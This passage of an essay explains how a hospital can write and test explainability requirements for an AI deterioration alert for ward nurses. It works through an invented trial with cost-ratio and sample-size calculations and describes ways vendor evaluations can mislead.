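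"The alert shall give a ward nurse, during her shift, information that helps her understand why the software raised it, so that she can decide whether to call the emergency team."

This is much better than the draft, but "helps her understand" is still very vague. Leue and colleagues count people as understanding something if they have at least one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, so a nurse who only recognises that the number on the screen is a risk score would qualify.

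Later in the paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition to require that the information be "provably correct" and "measurably" contribute to understanding, but they don't supply a scale, a pass mark or a comparison. If nurses answered 61% of quiz questions correctly with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation would have made a measurable contribution. "Provably correct" is too strict, because it would exclude most post-hoc explanations, which are only approximately true of the model. The paper illustrates its requirements with two imagined traffic scenarios and tests no users, so it offers no evidence of what a realistic pass mark would be.

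Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that every explainability requirement should include acceptance criteria. They derived ten qualities of a well-written requirement from a literature review, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. One is verifiability, meaning that an objective test can show whether the system satisfies the requirement. Another is completeness, which includes stating who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result.

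They also describe a failed attempt, in which a practitioner working with a language model produced a requirement for explanations that would "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check that they had worked.

But the ten qualities mostly concern wording, so a useless requirement can do well on them. "When the software raises an alert, it shall display an explanation of at most 40 words within two seconds" is clear and easy to verify, but a vendor could meet it with 40 random words. Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off their list, although practitioners ranked it highly, because nobody can tell from a requirement's text whether it matches what users need.

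### The requirement in seven fields

Dividing a requirement into fields makes gaps easier to see. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) does this for a credit card decision, with fields for the audience, the minimum content and a sample text. No field in its example describes how to check whether the applicant can use the explanation. The hospital's version adds a standard, a test and a consequence. Its figures are invented.

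| Field | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Audience | Qualified nurses on the medical and surgical wards, including new and agency staff |
| Explanandum | Why the software raised this alert for this patient: the three measurements that raised the score most, and how each has changed in the past 12 hours |
| Context | At the ward computer, with the patient's chart open and about a minute to read |
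| Goal | Fewer needless calls to the emergency team, without losing many needed ones |
| Standard | (a) On the wards' usual mix of alerts, the explanation saves more than 20 needless calls for every needed call it loses. (b) Nurses miss at most 2 more of every 100 deteriorating patients than they would without it, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a larger loss |
| Test | A randomised trial on true and false alerts from past patients, with three groups of nurses: alert alone, alert with a placebo text, alert with the explanation |
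| Failure | The vendor switches the explanation off, and the hospital decides separately whether to keep the alert. The vendor repeats the test after any major change to the model or the text |

The hospital can get ideas for the content by interviewing clinicians. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses about a similar Australian alert. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in a patient's vital signs, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. But these clinicians worked in intensive care, not on ordinary wards. Obaidi and colleagues also warn of a "why-not mentality", in which people who are asked whether they would like an explanation tend to say yes because they don't think of the drawbacks. Interviews therefore can't show that the content works.

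The trends also define more precisely what is being explained. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between explaining which inputs a system used and explaining how it used them. "Breathing rate" only identifies the input. "Breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 since midnight, which raised the score" also explains how the system used it, and the nurse can check the current rate by counting the patient's breaths.

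The vendor must separately show that these three measurements raised the score. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a claim about a model is verifiable if its audience accepts some method as adequate for checking it. The vendor could lower the breathing rate in a few hundred past cases and show that the score falls as the text implies.

This check needs no nurses, so it should come first. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, similarly places tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, all done on existing data, before studies of usefulness with people. But the hospital shouldn't reject an explanation just because it looks implausible, since it may accurately describe something absurd that the model has learned.

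To set the standard, the hospital has to decide how many needless calls it would accept to avoid missing one patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to get this number by asking clinicians how high a risk must be before they act. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of serious cancer is above 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 10% are one to nine. Similarly, a hospital that would accept 20 needless calls to avoid missing one patient wants a call whenever the patient's risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

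### The results of an invented trial

Suppose each group of nurses judges 800 true alerts, about patients who did deteriorate, and 200 false ones. These are the invented results:

| Group | Calls after true alerts (of 800) | Calls after false alerts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 760 | 160 |
| Alert with placebo text | 760 | 150 |
| Alert with explanation | 752 | 110 |

Compared with the alert alone, the explanation prevents 50 needless calls but also 8 needed ones. Since 50 / 8 = 6.25, it is worthwhile only if missing a patient is less bad than making 6.25 needless calls. Clinicians who think so would call only when the risk is above about 14%.

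The placebo text alone saves 10 needless calls, so the explanation's content accounts for only 40 of the 50. Compared with the placebo, the explanation is worthwhile only if missing a patient is less than 40 / 8 = 5 times as bad as making a needless call, which corresponds to a risk of about 17%. At the hospital's ratio of 20 to 1, the explanation does more harm than good on either comparison.

But these figures depend on the share of alerts that are true, and no ward is likely to reach 80%. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays. At the two alert levels studied, between 6% and 23% of alerts were true, depending on the score and the level. The invented trial uses a far higher share because lost calls are rare and hard to measure. At a realistic 10%, the hospital would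 need 8,000 alerts per group to include 800 true ones.

The hospital can instead apply the trial's rates to its own mix. The explanation lowered the share of true alerts that led to a call from 95% to 94%, and the share of false alerts that did so from 80% to 55%. If 10% of the alerts on its wards are true, then for every 1,000 alerts:

- needless calls saved = 900 × 0.25 = 225
- needed calls lost = 100 × 0.01 = 1

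The explanation now prevents 225 needless calls for each needed one it loses (180 compared with the placebo), so it easily meets standard (a). If the contract doesn't specify the mix, the vendor and the hospital could draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

This calculation assumes that nurses' response rates to true and false alerts would stay the same if nine out of ten alerts were false, but nurses may well become less responsive. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 362 sepsis alerts in which only 30% of nurses reported that an alert had changed a patient's management. Changing management isn't the same as making a call, but the result suggests that call rates of 95% after true alerts and 80% after false ones are optimistic. A large calculated saving is therefore a reason to proceed to a trial on the wards, where nurses can also look at the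 patient.

### Whether the lost calls are due to chance

Standard (b) concerns the 8 lost calls, a difference of 1 percentage point. If the alerts are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 800 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 800) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. A difference smaller than its standard error could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1.2 points to a loss of about 3.2, so the trial also can't exclude a loss larger than the 2 points the hospital allows. The explanation has neither met standard (b) nor clearly failed it.

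To have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 1 point, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.01² ≈ 8,100

true alerts, about ten times as many as in the trial. If each nurse judged 20 alerts in the same mix, that would take about 510 nurses per group instead of 50, and more if each nurse's decisions tend to be similar.

The hospital doesn't necessarily need such a large trial, because standard (b) requires only that the loss be below 2 points. If the explanation causes no loss, about 1,900 true alerts per group would give an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points. If it causes a loss of 1 point, the trial would again need about 8,100 per group.

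Requiring only "no statistically significant loss" would be a mistake, because a vendor could pass by running a small trial. With 80 true alerts per group, calls could fall from 76 to 70 without the drop reaching significance.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a person who must choose now should take the option with the best expected result, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Someone choosing between two bus routes home would sensibly take the one that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be chance. On this view, the hospital should use the explanation, provided it trusts the recalculated figures. Even at the pessimistic ends of both confidence intervals, the explanation would prevent about 145 needless calls and about 3 needed ones per 1,000 alerts, a ratio still better than 20 to 1.

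Whether that is good enough depends on why the hospital wrote standard (b). If the hospital only wanted to guard against losses that outweighed the gains, standard (a) already covers that. If it refuses to lose more than 2 patients in 100 however large the gains, it has to keep testing. The contract should provide for this inconclusive result as well as for failure, for example by allowing the explanation on half the wards, chosen at random, while the hospital collects more data.

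If the explanation fails and the hospital doesn't want the alert without it, an interpretable score is a possible replacement. Nurses can calculate one such score, the National Early Warning Score, without a computer. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison, it distinguished deteriorating patients from others better than two of the three AI scores did, but the best AI score was considerably more accurate. When both were set to detect about half of the deteriorations, 17.3% of the best AI score's alerts were true, compared with 9.5% of the National Early Warning Score's.

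### How such requirements go wrong

A vendor may offer satisfaction scores as proof. These can be recognized because they rate clarity or trust and include no count of decisions. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* measures "perceived explainability", the extent to which nurses feel that a triage system gives clear and understandable reasons. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* examines how heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff perceive different explanations in a prototype warning system. Such studies can help predict whether staff will accept an alert, or help designers choose between layouts, but they don't show whether nurses make better decisions.

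Moshkovitz and colleagues say that user studies should measure how well people do the task, not whether they find the explanations plausible or satisfying. Of the 34 people who answered their survey, only four had evaluated explanations with a user study.

A reader can easily spot a test run on the wrong audience by comparing the people named in the contract with the people in the study. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians unanimously rejected an explanation in the form of simple rules because they feared it would give less expert users a false sense of security. The researchers therefore never showed it to the nurses in the study. The physicians may have been right, but testing their prediction would require showing the rules to less expert users.

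If everyone in a trial sees explanations, its report will have no other success rate to compare theirs with. In the invented trial, nurses with the explanation decided correctly on 842 of 1,000 alerts (they called after 752 true alerts and didn't act on 90 false ones). A vendor could advertise this as 84% accuracy. Nurses with the alert alone were right 800 times. Even comparing 84% with 80% is misleading, because it counts a missed patient as no worse than a needless call.

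Finally, a study may include only cases in which the AI is right. A reader should look for the number of wrong outputs and be suspicious if the study doesn't give one. Rahman and colleagues reasonably used only correct predictions, because they wanted to see how clinicians react when two explanations of the same correct alert conflict. Their participants mostly didn't mind the conflict, but a hospital can't infer from this what nurses would do with a convincing explanation of a false alert.

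If a trial of the hypothetical alert had included only true cases, it would have found the 8 lost calls but none of the 50 saved ones. An explanation so alarming that nurses called the emergency team every time would also have got a perfect score.
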